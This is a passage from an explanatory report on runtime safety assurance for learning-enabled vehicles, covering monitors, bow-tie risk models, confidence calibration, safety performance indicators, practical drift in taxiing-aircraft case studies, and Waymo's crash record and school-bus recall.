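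Koutsoukos also reports a test on airport images from Boeing. The training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and the unfamiliar objects were people. Given a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the detector scored the unfamiliar one as stranger about 85% of the time. That is much better than chance, but probably not good enough for an alarm with few false positives. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that 1% of familiar images exceed would detect only about a fifth of the unfamiliar ones.

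Unusual images are also not the same as dangerous ones. An oddly shaped cloud may not affect steering, while an ordinary-looking shadow can send the aircraft off the runway. To turn a warning about an image into a probability of harm, engineers need a model of what happens next.

### Bow-tie diagrams that change with conditions

A bow-tie diagram is one such model. Its centre is the top event, the moment when control over a hazard is lost. Lines run from threats on the left, through the top event, to harmful consequences on the right. Barriers on the left should prevent the top event, and those on the right should keep it from causing harm. For the taxiing aircraft, a shadow across the centreline could be a threat, drifting past 2 metres could be the top event, and leaving the pavement could be the consequence. The emergency brake would be a barrier on the right.

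Engineers usually draw these diagrams at the design stage, and any numbers in them stay fixed. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, let the numbers depend on conditions that the vehicle can observe. Their main example is a simulated car that encounters pedestrians and other vehicles in its path. A learned controller is the first barrier, and a radar-based emergency brake is the second. The top event is approaching an obstruction too fast. For each threat, the collision rate is

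R(collision) = R(threat) × (1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the probabilities that the two barriers work under the present weather, faults and monitor readings. The program adds the results for the two threats.

To estimate these probabilities, the team simulated one threat at a time and counted how often the barrier worked, using 300 simulations for the learned controller. They estimated the effects of blur, blocked cameras and other conditions separately and then combined them, which needs far less data than testing every combination. The emergency brake worked about 83% of the time in little or no rain but about 6% in the heaviest rain, which added noise to the radar signal. With invented figures of one threat a minute and a learned controller that fails to deal with 40% of them, the expected collision rate is about 0.07 per minute in little or no rain and 0.38 per minute in the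 heaviest rain.

The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently given the observed conditions. If fog affects both the camera and the radar but the model leaves it out, the barriers will fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities, and the estimate will be too low.

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte's estimates in 608 simulated scenes with rain, excessive brightness and camera faults. The car averaged 0.83 collisions per minute, far too many for real roads. The researchers compared ReSonAte's changing estimate with a fixed estimate set to that average, which could be known only after the tests. The changing estimate still fitted the results better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7. Averaged over the scenes, it made the observed number of collisions about 5% more probable than the fixed estimate did.

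The errors had a pattern that matters for an assurance case. For estimates of up to one collision per minute, the fitted trend was

observed rate = 0.85 × estimated rate + 0.16

When ReSonAte estimated 0.1 collisions per minute, the trend gives about 0.24. For an estimate of 3, a line fitted to all the scenes gives only about 1.8. An operator can still use estimates like these to see which situations are worse. But they were too low for the safest scenes, whose collision rates are closest to those an assurance case would claim.

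The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs add about 0.2 seconds, in which the taxiing aircraft would travel about 2.5 metres at 25 knots. In a second example, a simulated underwater vehicle lost power in one of its thrusters, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. The estimate moved in the right direction, but the example does not show whether either number was correct.

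### Combining confidence in separate assumptions

A vehicle whose safety rests on a mathematical proof can monitor the proof's assumptions. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) illustrates this with an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Reachability analysis shows that the vehicle will do both if certain assumptions hold. It must be in a state that the proof covers and respond to commands roughly as the model predicts. Its sonar must locate the pipeline accurately, and its obstacle detector must not miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there, or badly misjudge the distance.

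These assumptions don't all matter at once. While the detector reports no obstacle, the accuracy of its distance estimates is irrelevant. Once it has detected the obstacle, the assumption about missed obstacles becomes irrelevant, at least if there is only one obstacle. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions avoids needless alarms. The vehicle may stay safe even when a relevant assumption fails, so the probability that all the relevant ones hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety.

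The simplest way to combine the monitors is to multiply their probabilities. If murky water tends to break several assumptions together, multiplying counts the same problem more than once, so the resulting confidence is too low, which is a safe error. The resulting confidence is too high when the assumptions tend to fail at different times. For example, multiplying five confidences of 90% gives 59%, but if no two assumptions ever fail together, all five hold only 50% of the time.

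The follow-up paper *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of combining the probabilities from two monitors. One monitor checked whether a simulated underwater vehicle was in a state the proof covered, and the other checked whether it moved as the model predicted. Each run had a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin. The task was to predict whether the vehicle would stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Over 194 runs, the product of the two probabilities ranked a safe moment above an unsafe one 82% of the time, compared with 80% and 66% for the separate monitors. The product differed from the actual frequency of safety by an average of 11 percentage points.

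The researchers also adjusted the monitors to be more cautious. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overconfidence but raised the average error to 31 points. For a simulated car trying to climb a hill, it made one monitor more overconfident in its readings above 90%, and the combined readings were still up to 18 points too high. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest treating such readings as an early warning, not as a final judgment on safety.

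They also prove a limit on the overconfidence. Let x be the product of the two readings, and let e₁ and e₂ be the largest errors of the two monitors. If the assumptions are independent given x, and x is at least as large as both errors, the probability that both hold is at least

(x − e₁)(x − e₂)

For a combined reading of 90% and errors of up to 5 points, this guarantees only 72%.

### The dispute over quantified confidence

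Some safety engineers distrust any attempt to put a number on confidence. Much of the case against it comes from *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, in which the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating how much confidence an assurance argument justifies. Most of the methods start with scores for the evidence, often from expert judgement, and combine these scores step by step up to the top claim. The researchers found examples in which nine of the methods gave implausible answers. For two of the other three, they had no worked example to start from.

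In one of their examples, the argument covers 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them is nearly worthless. This lowers the calculated support for the safety claim only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards offsets it. Merging 19 of the hazards into one then lowers the support to 0.08, although the system and the evidence haven't changed. With another method, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduces confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%.

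Denney and Pai, who helped develop the taxiing measure, had earlier proposed one of the nine methods with Habli, and it was the kind of method that Graydon and Holloway criticised. Asaadi and colleagues say their new work differs because the older methods follow the structure of an argument and depend on subjective scores, whereas an assurance measure models the aircraft and can be compared with measurements. Graydon and Holloway make a similar distinction when they set aside a method that uses a Bayesian network to analyse software, because its results serve as evidence within an argument and don't measure confidence in the argument.

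The reply is convincing about testing. No single event can show that 80% confidence in an argument was wrong, and there are rarely enough safety arguments to check such confidence against accident records. By contrast, a simulator can compare thousands of readings of the taxiing measure with the aircraft's true position.

But a model of the system can have the same faults as a model of an argument. The taxiing model's nine ranges cause a problem much like the one caused by merging hazards. If the model has no information and gives each range the same probability, it puts 2/9, or 22%, beyond the 2-metre limits. That is below the 30% trigger, so the program would not reject the claim on that basis alone. If the designers had divided each of the two outer ranges into three, equal probabilities would put 6/13, or 46%, beyond the limits, and the program would reject the claim even though nothing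 about the aircraft had changed. An outlier detector may catch many such situations, but in the rest, the choice of ranges should not decide the outcome.

### Checking whether 95% means 95%

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for a method that measures confidence. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results, harmless differences between arguments should have little effect, and higher confidence should correspond to fewer accidents. All three tests also apply to assurance measures. For example, two teams could build separate models of the same aircraft and compare the readings, and a team could change its ranges to see how much the readings change.

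The third test becomes a calibration check. Engineers collect all the moments when the model gave a confidence of about 95% and count how often the aircraft was within 2 metres. They repeat this for the other confidence levels. Ruchkin and colleagues use ten levels and report the average gap between confidence and frequency, the largest gap, and, most important for safety, the largest gap where confidence exceeds frequency.

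The specificity and sensitivity in the table above don't test whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. A model that gave a 60% probability of being within the limit during every violation and 80% at all other times would score perfectly under the 30% rule. Both probabilities would be wrong, because the aircraft would be within the limit 0% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. Calibration alone isn't enough either, since a model that always gives the long-run average is perfectly calibrated but can't warn of a particular violation.

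The counts should also be kept separately for each set of conditions. Suppose that when the reading is 95%, the aircraft is within the limit 99% of the time in the morning but only 75% of the time in the afternoon. If five-sixths of these readings come from mornings, the overall figure is exactly 95%, which hides the fact that the afternoon readings are too high.

Such a check takes a modest amount of data for readings near the trigger. If a reading of 95% is accurate, then among 400 moments with that reading, each from a different run, the share without a violation would normally be between about 93% and 97%. To check a reading of 99.9999%, the engineers would need about 3 million independent moments without a violation, by the same calculation as for failure-free testing. An assurance measure that has been well tested for deciding when to slow down can therefore still be almost untested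 as evidence for a one-in-a-million claim.

Forecasts are harder to check in service than estimates of the present position. If the model forecasts a violation and the aircraft stops, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Engineers can still check forecasts by letting simulated aircraft continue after an alarm, or by recording them while a pilot steers, although the forecasts then have to allow for what the pilot does.

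### Doubt about the argument itself

Even a perfectly calibrated measure doesn't show that the rest of the assurance case is right. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend using numerical confidence to assess this, but only after assessors have looked for objections and decided that the argument is logically sound. The assessors then estimate how likely each claim is to be true. An argument with worthless evidence about one hazard would fail the first stage, so nobody would calculate a misleadingly high average for it.

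This answers many of Graydon and Holloway's examples, but it doesn't provide the experiments or historical studies they asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby describe their probabilities as subjective judgements, and they dismiss the example with divided hazards as contrived. Small doubts can also add up to a large one in a typical argument, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out. If we have 99% confidence in each of a hundred independent claims, the probability that all of them are true is only 37%. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying probabilities as a general rule, and they use different formulas depending on how the claims support one another.

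They also give a simple formula for the effect of doubt on risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the argument for the taxiing aircraft supports a rate of one excursion in a million runs, and the rate would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 51 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Reducing the overall risk to 2 in a million would take 99.9% confidence in the argument, and that confidence level can't be checked against the aircraft's position.

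## How is the case revised when violations are counted in service?

When an aircraft enters service, its assurance case contains estimates, such as how often a safeguard works or how often the runway markings are hard to see. Every day of taxiing adds a few observations, some of which will conflict with those estimates. Engineers can use these observations to revise the case if they know which claim each one bears on.

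### Tying a measurement to a claim

A safety indicator is a quantity measured over a set exposure, such as a number of operations, and compared with a threshold. Denney and Pai turn their target of one runway excursion per million taxi operations into an indicator by counting excursions over a million operations. They link each indicator to a claim in the argument, or to an event or safeguard in a bow-tie diagram, so a count above the threshold identifies the part of the case it contradicts.

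UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use such measurements and calls them safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains why an indicator needs both a threshold and a claim. Whether a camera that misses 1% of objects is good enough depends on what the vehicle's other sensors catch, so the 1% means little until engineers set a limit for that vehicle. Smooth cornering matters to passengers, but it isn't a safety indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

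If a measurement breaks its threshold, the linked claim is false. But a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the limit, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. UL 4600 therefore requires both lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as excursions, and leading indicators, which count earlier signs of trouble, such as drifts past 2 metres. The standard highly recommends comparing predictions based on the leading indicators with later measurements from the lagging ones. For the taxiing aircraft, this would test the argument that links drifts to excursions. Developers must also record which version of the system each measurement came from.

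UL says the standard it publishes sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, so somebody else has to choose the thresholds. A threshold on a rare event can be a weak check. Suppose an indicator allows at most one excursion per million operations. A fleet whose true rate is exactly one per million has a 26% chance of two or more in the next million, and would then fail. A fleet with three times that rate has a 20% chance of passing. Koopman and Kane say that if the budget is one incident per 100 million kilometres, one incident doesn't refute the claim, and engineers have to look at the history of the whole fleet.

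### Ten taxi operations, step by step

Denney and Pai work through a revision of the assurance case for an aircraft that taxis at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway. Their figures are illustrative and don't come from a real aircraft.

One safeguard disengages the neural network when its position estimates are no longer good enough. In development tests, it worked 24 times out of 32. Denney and Pai represent these results by a beta distribution, Beta(24, 8), which is a curve over the possible values of the safeguard's success probability. Its mean is 24/32, or 75%, and the curve narrows as the counts grow.

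After deployment, the operator wants aircraft to clear the runway faster, so it lets the network steer through larger deviations before the safeguard acts. Over the next ten operations in these conditions, the safeguard fails four times by the original standard. The update adds the new successes and failures to the old ones:

Beta(24, 8) → Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12)

The new mean is 30/42, or 71.4%. Statisticians call this beta-binomial updating, because a beta distribution describes the unknown probability and a binomial distribution describes the counts.

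Denney and Pai also update their estimate of the chance that the runway markings are hard to see. They reason that the markings must have been hard to see each time the safeguard failed, which moves the distribution from Beta(10, 190) to Beta(14, 196) and its mean from 5% to 6.7%. They then put both updated means and the figures for the other safeguards into the risk calculation behind the bow-tie diagram. The estimated chance of a runway departure rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000. Dividing the new estimate by the approved baseline gives a risk ratio of 1.49.

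Next, the operator also allows larger deviations before the emergency brake acts. The brake now works about 96% of the time, and the estimate rises tenfold, to about 2.4 in 10,000. This implies that the brake previously failed only about 0.4% of the time.

| Stage | Estimated departures per 100,000 operations | Risk category | Ratio to the approved baseline | Ratio to a target of 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
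| At approval | 1.60 | Low | 1 | 1.6 |
| First safeguard relaxed | 2.39 | Low | 1.49 | 2.4 |
| Brake relaxed too | 24 | Medium | 15 | 24 |

Denney and Pai give the last risk ratio as about 10, which fits a comparison with the second row. But they define the ratio relative to the approved baseline, which makes it 15.

### How practical drift stays hidden

This sequence is an example of practical drift, a gradual rise in risk as people relax safeguards in daily use without visible harm. Both changes had a sensible purpose. The first left the risk category unchanged, so anyone who looked only at the category would have concluded that it was harmless. Even after the second, there is a 79% chance that the next 1,000 operations in these conditions pass without a runway departure, and that clean record would seem to justify both changes. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with the traffic when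 everybody exceeds the speed limit, which isn't always unsafe but raises the risk.

The risk ratio can reveal the rise before an accident happens. Denney and Pai suggest calculating it repeatedly and fitting a line, whose slope shows how fast the risk is changing. They also insist that failures be counted by the original definition after the operator relaxes the safeguard. If the definition were relaxed too, late disengagements would no longer be counted and the ratio would stay close to 1.

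The first step of the example is only partly drift, however, because Denney and Pai use the term for changes inside the system and treat changes in the surroundings separately. In their update, the safeguard's failure probability rises by a seventh, while the chance of hard-to-see markings rises by a third. Most of the increase to 1.49 therefore comes from the runway markings rather than the relaxed safeguard.

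The two updates are also based on different interpretations of the same ten operations. If the markings were hard to see in only four of them, the safeguard was needed only four times and failed each time, so the other six operations don't count as successes. If it worked six times, the markings must have been hard to see in all ten. The risk from hard-to-see markings would rise by a factor of 1.8 in the first case and 2.2 in the second, instead of the 1.5 that the published figures give. An indicator for a safeguard therefore needs to count how often the safeguard was needed.

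### A baseline above its own target

The last column of the table uses Denney and Pai's limit for these conditions, one excursion per 100,000 operations, based on the assumption that a tenth of all operations take place in them. The approved baseline already exceeds this limit by 60%. Denney and Pai nevertheless assume that the baseline meets the target, and report a breach only after the second change.

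If these conditions made up a tenth of operations, they alone would cause 1.6 excursions per million operations, more than the allowance for all conditions combined. The figures are consistent only if the conditions make up no more than about 6% of operations. This doesn't affect the method, but it matters when reading the example, because a risk ratio of 1 means only that the aircraft is no worse than when the regulator approved it. Someone still has to show that the approved level was acceptable.

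Denney and Pai use a ratio partly because people have good reason to doubt absolute estimates of rare events, and some errors in those estimates cancel out in a ratio. For example, if the brake had always been ten times less reliable than assumed, the first risk ratio would still be 1.49. This also means that the ratio cannot be used to detect that error.

### How much ten operations can change

A safeguard that still works 75% of the time has about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten operations, so four failures in such a small sample are weak evidence that relaxing it did any harm.

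The indicator that Denney and Pai derive for this safeguard allows at most two failures in ten operations. An unchanged safeguard would exceed that limit in 47% of ten-operation periods, and one whose success rate had dropped to 60% would stay within it in 17%. False alarms are common because the threshold is based on a success rate of about 83%, one standard deviation above the rate found in testing. Counting failures over more operations would reduce both kinds of error, but the operator would wait longer for each result.

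The averages do not show how uncertain the estimates are. After the update, the safeguard's success probability could plausibly be between about 57% and 84%. Combined with the uncertainty about the markings, this means the true chance of a departure could be roughly half or twice the estimated 2.39 in 100,000, even if every other number is exact. The prototype software uses only the means in its calculation, and Denney and Pai plan to include the uncertainty later.

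Development tests have the same weight as operations in service, so a large test campaign can make the estimate very slow to respond. Suppose the safeguard had worked in 2,400 of 3,200 tests. Four failures in ten operations would then lower the mean only from 75% to 74.95%. If relaxing the safeguard had cut its success rate to 50%, the estimate would take about 4,800 operations to fall to 60%, compared with 48 after the original 32 tests. The formula assumes a fixed success probability, but practical drift changes it. Comparing recent operations with the old estimate is a better way to detect a change than pooling the two.

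Pooling also assumes that the tests resemble service. Denney and Pai leave this to be established in the original safety case. If the test team hid the markings suddenly and completely, but in service they fade slowly in rain, the two counts measure different abilities of the controller.

If the safeguard had worked in all 32 tests, the same recipe would give a mean success rate of 100% with no uncertainty, but 32 tests without a failure support only the claim that the safeguard fails at most about 9% of the time. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record gives a more reasonable mean of 97%. Conservative Bayesian inference would be more cautious, but Denney and Pai say they have not yet explored it.

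### Failures that nobody records

The formula treats every operation without a recorded failure as a success. If two of the four failures are not recorded, the update gives Beta(32, 10), with a mean of 76.2%. The estimate goes up although the safeguard is performing worse, and the indicator passes with two recorded failures in ten operations.

Ratiu and colleagues include dependable collection among the claims that a developer should support, but they don't look for objections to it because they consider it less uncertain than the other claims. That seems right for storing and transmitting a signal that the vehicle has already detected, but it is less convincing for failures that the vehicle doesn't detect. If a safeguard fails to disengage a network whose output is badly wrong, there may be no signal, and only an independent position measurement would reveal the failure.

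Successful interventions are hard to classify too. Salako and Muhammad explain that if a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, that doesn't show braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct from the log what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on the model they use. When a log doesn't separate missed dangers from needless interventions, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures (three splits for two failures) and reporting the lowest result.

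### Correcting the estimate, the system or the argument

When an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers should investigate the cause. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of automated trucks that aren't allowed to drive in heavy snow. The safety argument includes the claim that the trucks recognise such snow, and the indicator is the share of heavy snowfalls that they miss. If that share is too high, the engineers may find that the threshold rested on a wrong assumption and recalibrate it. If the trucks do miss too much heavy snow, they need better sensors or a smaller operating domain, and the safety argument has to change to match.

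Sometimes the argument itself has a gap. In the same example, the template for the argument covers detecting that the truck has left its domain, but not whether detection leads to a safe manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues add the missing claim and say that the template needs correcting too, because other cases may depend on it. Developers write a conventional assurance case once, before approval. Denney and colleagues hold that if operation forces a change to the argument in such a case, the argument was invalid to begin with.

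For the taxiing aircraft, four failures in ten could justify any of these responses. The engineers might count failures over a longer exposure, because the indicator would exceed its limit almost half the time even if the safeguard had not changed. They might restore the original disengagement distance. If the failures all happened where another runway crosses, they might have to add crossings to the argument as a separate cause.

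Changing the threshold is usually the easiest response and also the most likely to turn into practical drift. An operator who relaxes the limit after every alarm will eventually have an indicator that never raises one. Any change to the threshold therefore needs a reason that would have been convincing before the alarm.

The vehicles also have to be safe while the investigation continues. Ratiu and colleagues list interim measures that range from lowering speeds and shrinking the permitted area to grounding the fleet. They also propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One raises an alarm when an accident happens although none of the leading indicators had failed, another when new violations arrive before the team has finished analysing the old ones, and a third when the same violations continue after a supposed fix.

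### An update that reacts faster

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a method for cases where beta-binomial updating responds too slowly. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. In a window with r acceptable observations and s violations, the three shares are

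r/(r + s + 2),  s/(r + s + 2)  and  2/(r + s + 2)

The method first adds this evidence to the earlier evidence, much as a beta-binomial update does. It then turns part of the belief in the claim into disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the indicator has failed.

The example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. In service, a monitor checks ten camera frames at a time, and a frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. If four of the ten frames are violations, simply adding the counts to the test record would lower the estimate from 95.7% to 95.5%. With the penalty, on the simplest reading of "in proportion", a third of the belief would immediately become disbelief.

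The resulting belief is no longer an estimate of a rate. If violations stay at one frame in ten, each window removes about a twelfth of the belief. Because the test record is large, new evidence has little influence, and belief keeps falling far below 90%. An operator could use such a number as an alarm, but couldn't compare it with a target of one excursion in a million runs. Herd and Heinemann see their method as a complement to Denney and Pai's risk calculation.

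The method was tested only in simulation, where the true positions of the cones are known. It also assumes that the windows are independent, and successive camera frames often aren't.

### NASA's rovers and the search for field use

In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues applied a similar approach at NASA to Troupe, a planned fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. Each rover estimates its position using a filter that smooths noisy radio measurements. Very large errors can disrupt the filter, so the design includes two controls that should catch them first. The initial assurance case assumed that these controls catch 99% of large errors.

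The team wrote the requirements in a restricted form of English that software can translate into temporal logic. Other tools turned the translated requirements into monitoring programs that run on the rover and send their findings to the ground control screens. One monitor checks that position quality recovers within a second of becoming critical. Another counts impossible changes of position.

In the reported test, one rover stood on a table for a minute, then people moved it around, took it off the table and put it back. The count of impossible changes correctly rose when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable. The position quality sometimes dropped below its best range, but it never became critical after start-up.

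The test shows that measurements tied to a requirement in the assurance case can be displayed on an operator's screen. It doesn't test the 99% figure, because that would require counting missed errors as well as caught ones. Even with an independent position measurement, the team would need about 300 large errors, all caught, to support the figure with 95% confidence. Sljivo and colleagues leave the last step, feeding the measurements directly into the assurance case, for future work.

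Field use of continually updated safety cases still seems rare. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) describes practical applications as scarce and takes robots that work alongside people as a real-world application. In the more recent work on road vehicles, Herd and Heinemann use a simulator, Loba and colleagues use a worked example, and Salako and Muhammad use a synthetic log, so this work doesn't add examples of field use. None of them reports how often an indicator raised a false alarm in service, or whether one detected practical drift before an accident occurred.

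## What do the records of driverless cars show?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the largest record of a learned controller in everyday service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in American cities with nobody at the wheel, and they had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But since September 2025 they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

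### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo regularly updates a data page that covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts below are calculated from its rates and mileage.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 182 | 1,023 |
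| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |

The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires from every driverless operator, and they include crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Both datasets exclude freeways. The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars from the human population, while a collision with a Waymo car usually involves only one from Waymo's fleet. Counting crashes instead would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to the human rate.

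NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate it uses for human drivers by nearly half. Without that correction the reduction would be 74%, so the main result holds even if the estimate is poor. Minor crashes are harder to compare. Since June 2025, operators have not had to report some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, so Waymo (2025) dropped its comparison of damage-only crashes.

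The location adjustment matters more. Human crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, so Waymo weights the human rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. After this adjustment, the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates differ much less (0.67, 0.86 and 0.56), so its rate is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes expected at the human rate. If Waymo moved some of its driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the overall reduction would fall even if the cars drove as before.

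Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. This probably makes its cars look worse than they are. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says its fleet drives about four times the human share of overnight miles, and human crash rates are higher at night.

The confidence intervals treat crashes as random events with a constant average rate. For the 182 injury crashes, they give a reduction of about 79% to 85%. For the serious crashes, of which there were only three, the range is about 85% to 99%. These intervals account for chance variation in the number of crashes but not for errors in the benchmark, and Waymo acknowledges that it has no simple way to put an interval on the correction for unreported crashes.

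Waymo also pools all its software versions. It points out that research on automatic emergency braking does the same, even across manufacturers, and that splitting the miles would make each estimate less certain. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but it is less helpful for judging the version now on the road. If one release drove 35 million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, it would add about 23 crashes to the total, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%.

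### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of those reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

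The 68% reduction depends on a judgement by the IIHS researchers, who read 736 federal reports on automated vehicles and decided that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of those crashes. If they had settled on 30%, the reduction would have been about 57%. The results also varied by city. There were 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

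Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the human benchmark. They argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with a human fleet of old cars and distracted drivers mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. An insurance study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, addresses the age of the cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for the whole driving population and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

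Both benchmarks still include distracted and drunk drivers. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles impaired people drive. But beating the average doesn't establish that the car drives as well as a sober, attentive person, which a regulator may want to know.

Infobae also quotes two specialists on the limits of such data. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who helped define safety performance indicators, warns that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and minor incidents. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks the current reporting system is too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless services.

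Operators don't have to disclose their driverless mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo volunteers the figure, and it had no comparable mileage for other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can cover all the driverless operators that report crashes. This comparison can show, for example, that an unusually large share of an operator's crashes are rear-end collisions, but not whether the operator crashes often.

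### What 271 million miles can say about deaths

Kalra and Paddock published their figure of 275 million miles without a death in 2016. At the time, a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed twelve and a half years to drive that far. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in early 2026, a rate that covers the same distance in about 16 months.

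Waymo's total at the end of June 2026 was just under 275 million miles, but those miles include at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the comparison includes human drivers' crashes regardless of fault, so it has to include this one too.

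If that was the only death, the 95% upper limit is 4.7 deaths in 271.3 million miles, or about 1.7 per 100 million. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million since 2014. The fleet's death rate could therefore be somewhat higher than that of human drivers, or much lower. At the human rate, the fleet would have had three or four deaths on average, with an 11% to 20% chance of at most one.

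With one death on the record, it takes about 435 million miles to bring the upper limit on the death rate down to 1.09 per 100 million miles, the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used for their figure. It would take about 1.5 billion miles without any deaths to show that deaths have fallen by 82%, as injury crashes have. These figures are rough because the national rate counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes freeways and country roads.

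Waymo agrees that its cars have not driven far enough to give a separate result on deaths. It cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The three serious crashes on real roads, compared with 58 expected, are probably better evidence than the simulation. They make a high death rate less plausible, but a car could prevent most serious injuries and still have a rare fault that kills people.

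### What the figures do in Waymo's safety case

Waymo uses a safety case, made before each new release, rather than the crash record to decide whether the release is safe enough. The top-level goal of the case is "absence of unreasonable risk". Engineers break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria and test each new combination of hardware and software against them. One test compares the software's collision avoidance with that of a model driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, a stricter standard than the average driver. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a secondary summary, dates Waymo's paper on this approach to 2023 and mentions a procedure called the Case Credibility Assessment.

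Crash data become available only after deployment. If releases that passed the process have few injury crashes, Waymo has more reason to trust the process when it approves the next release. This is sensible, but the data are evidence about past approvals. They support a new release only if the process reliably catches bad updates, and it failed to catch one in August 2025.

### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. A recording is enough to tell whether a car broke this rule, even if no child was nearby.

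Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), reports that its cars stopped or slowed for buses and then drove on too early. The software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and the new predictions sometimes caused it to classify the car as blocking the bus. The older feature then made the car drive on. Testing each part separately might not have revealed a fault.

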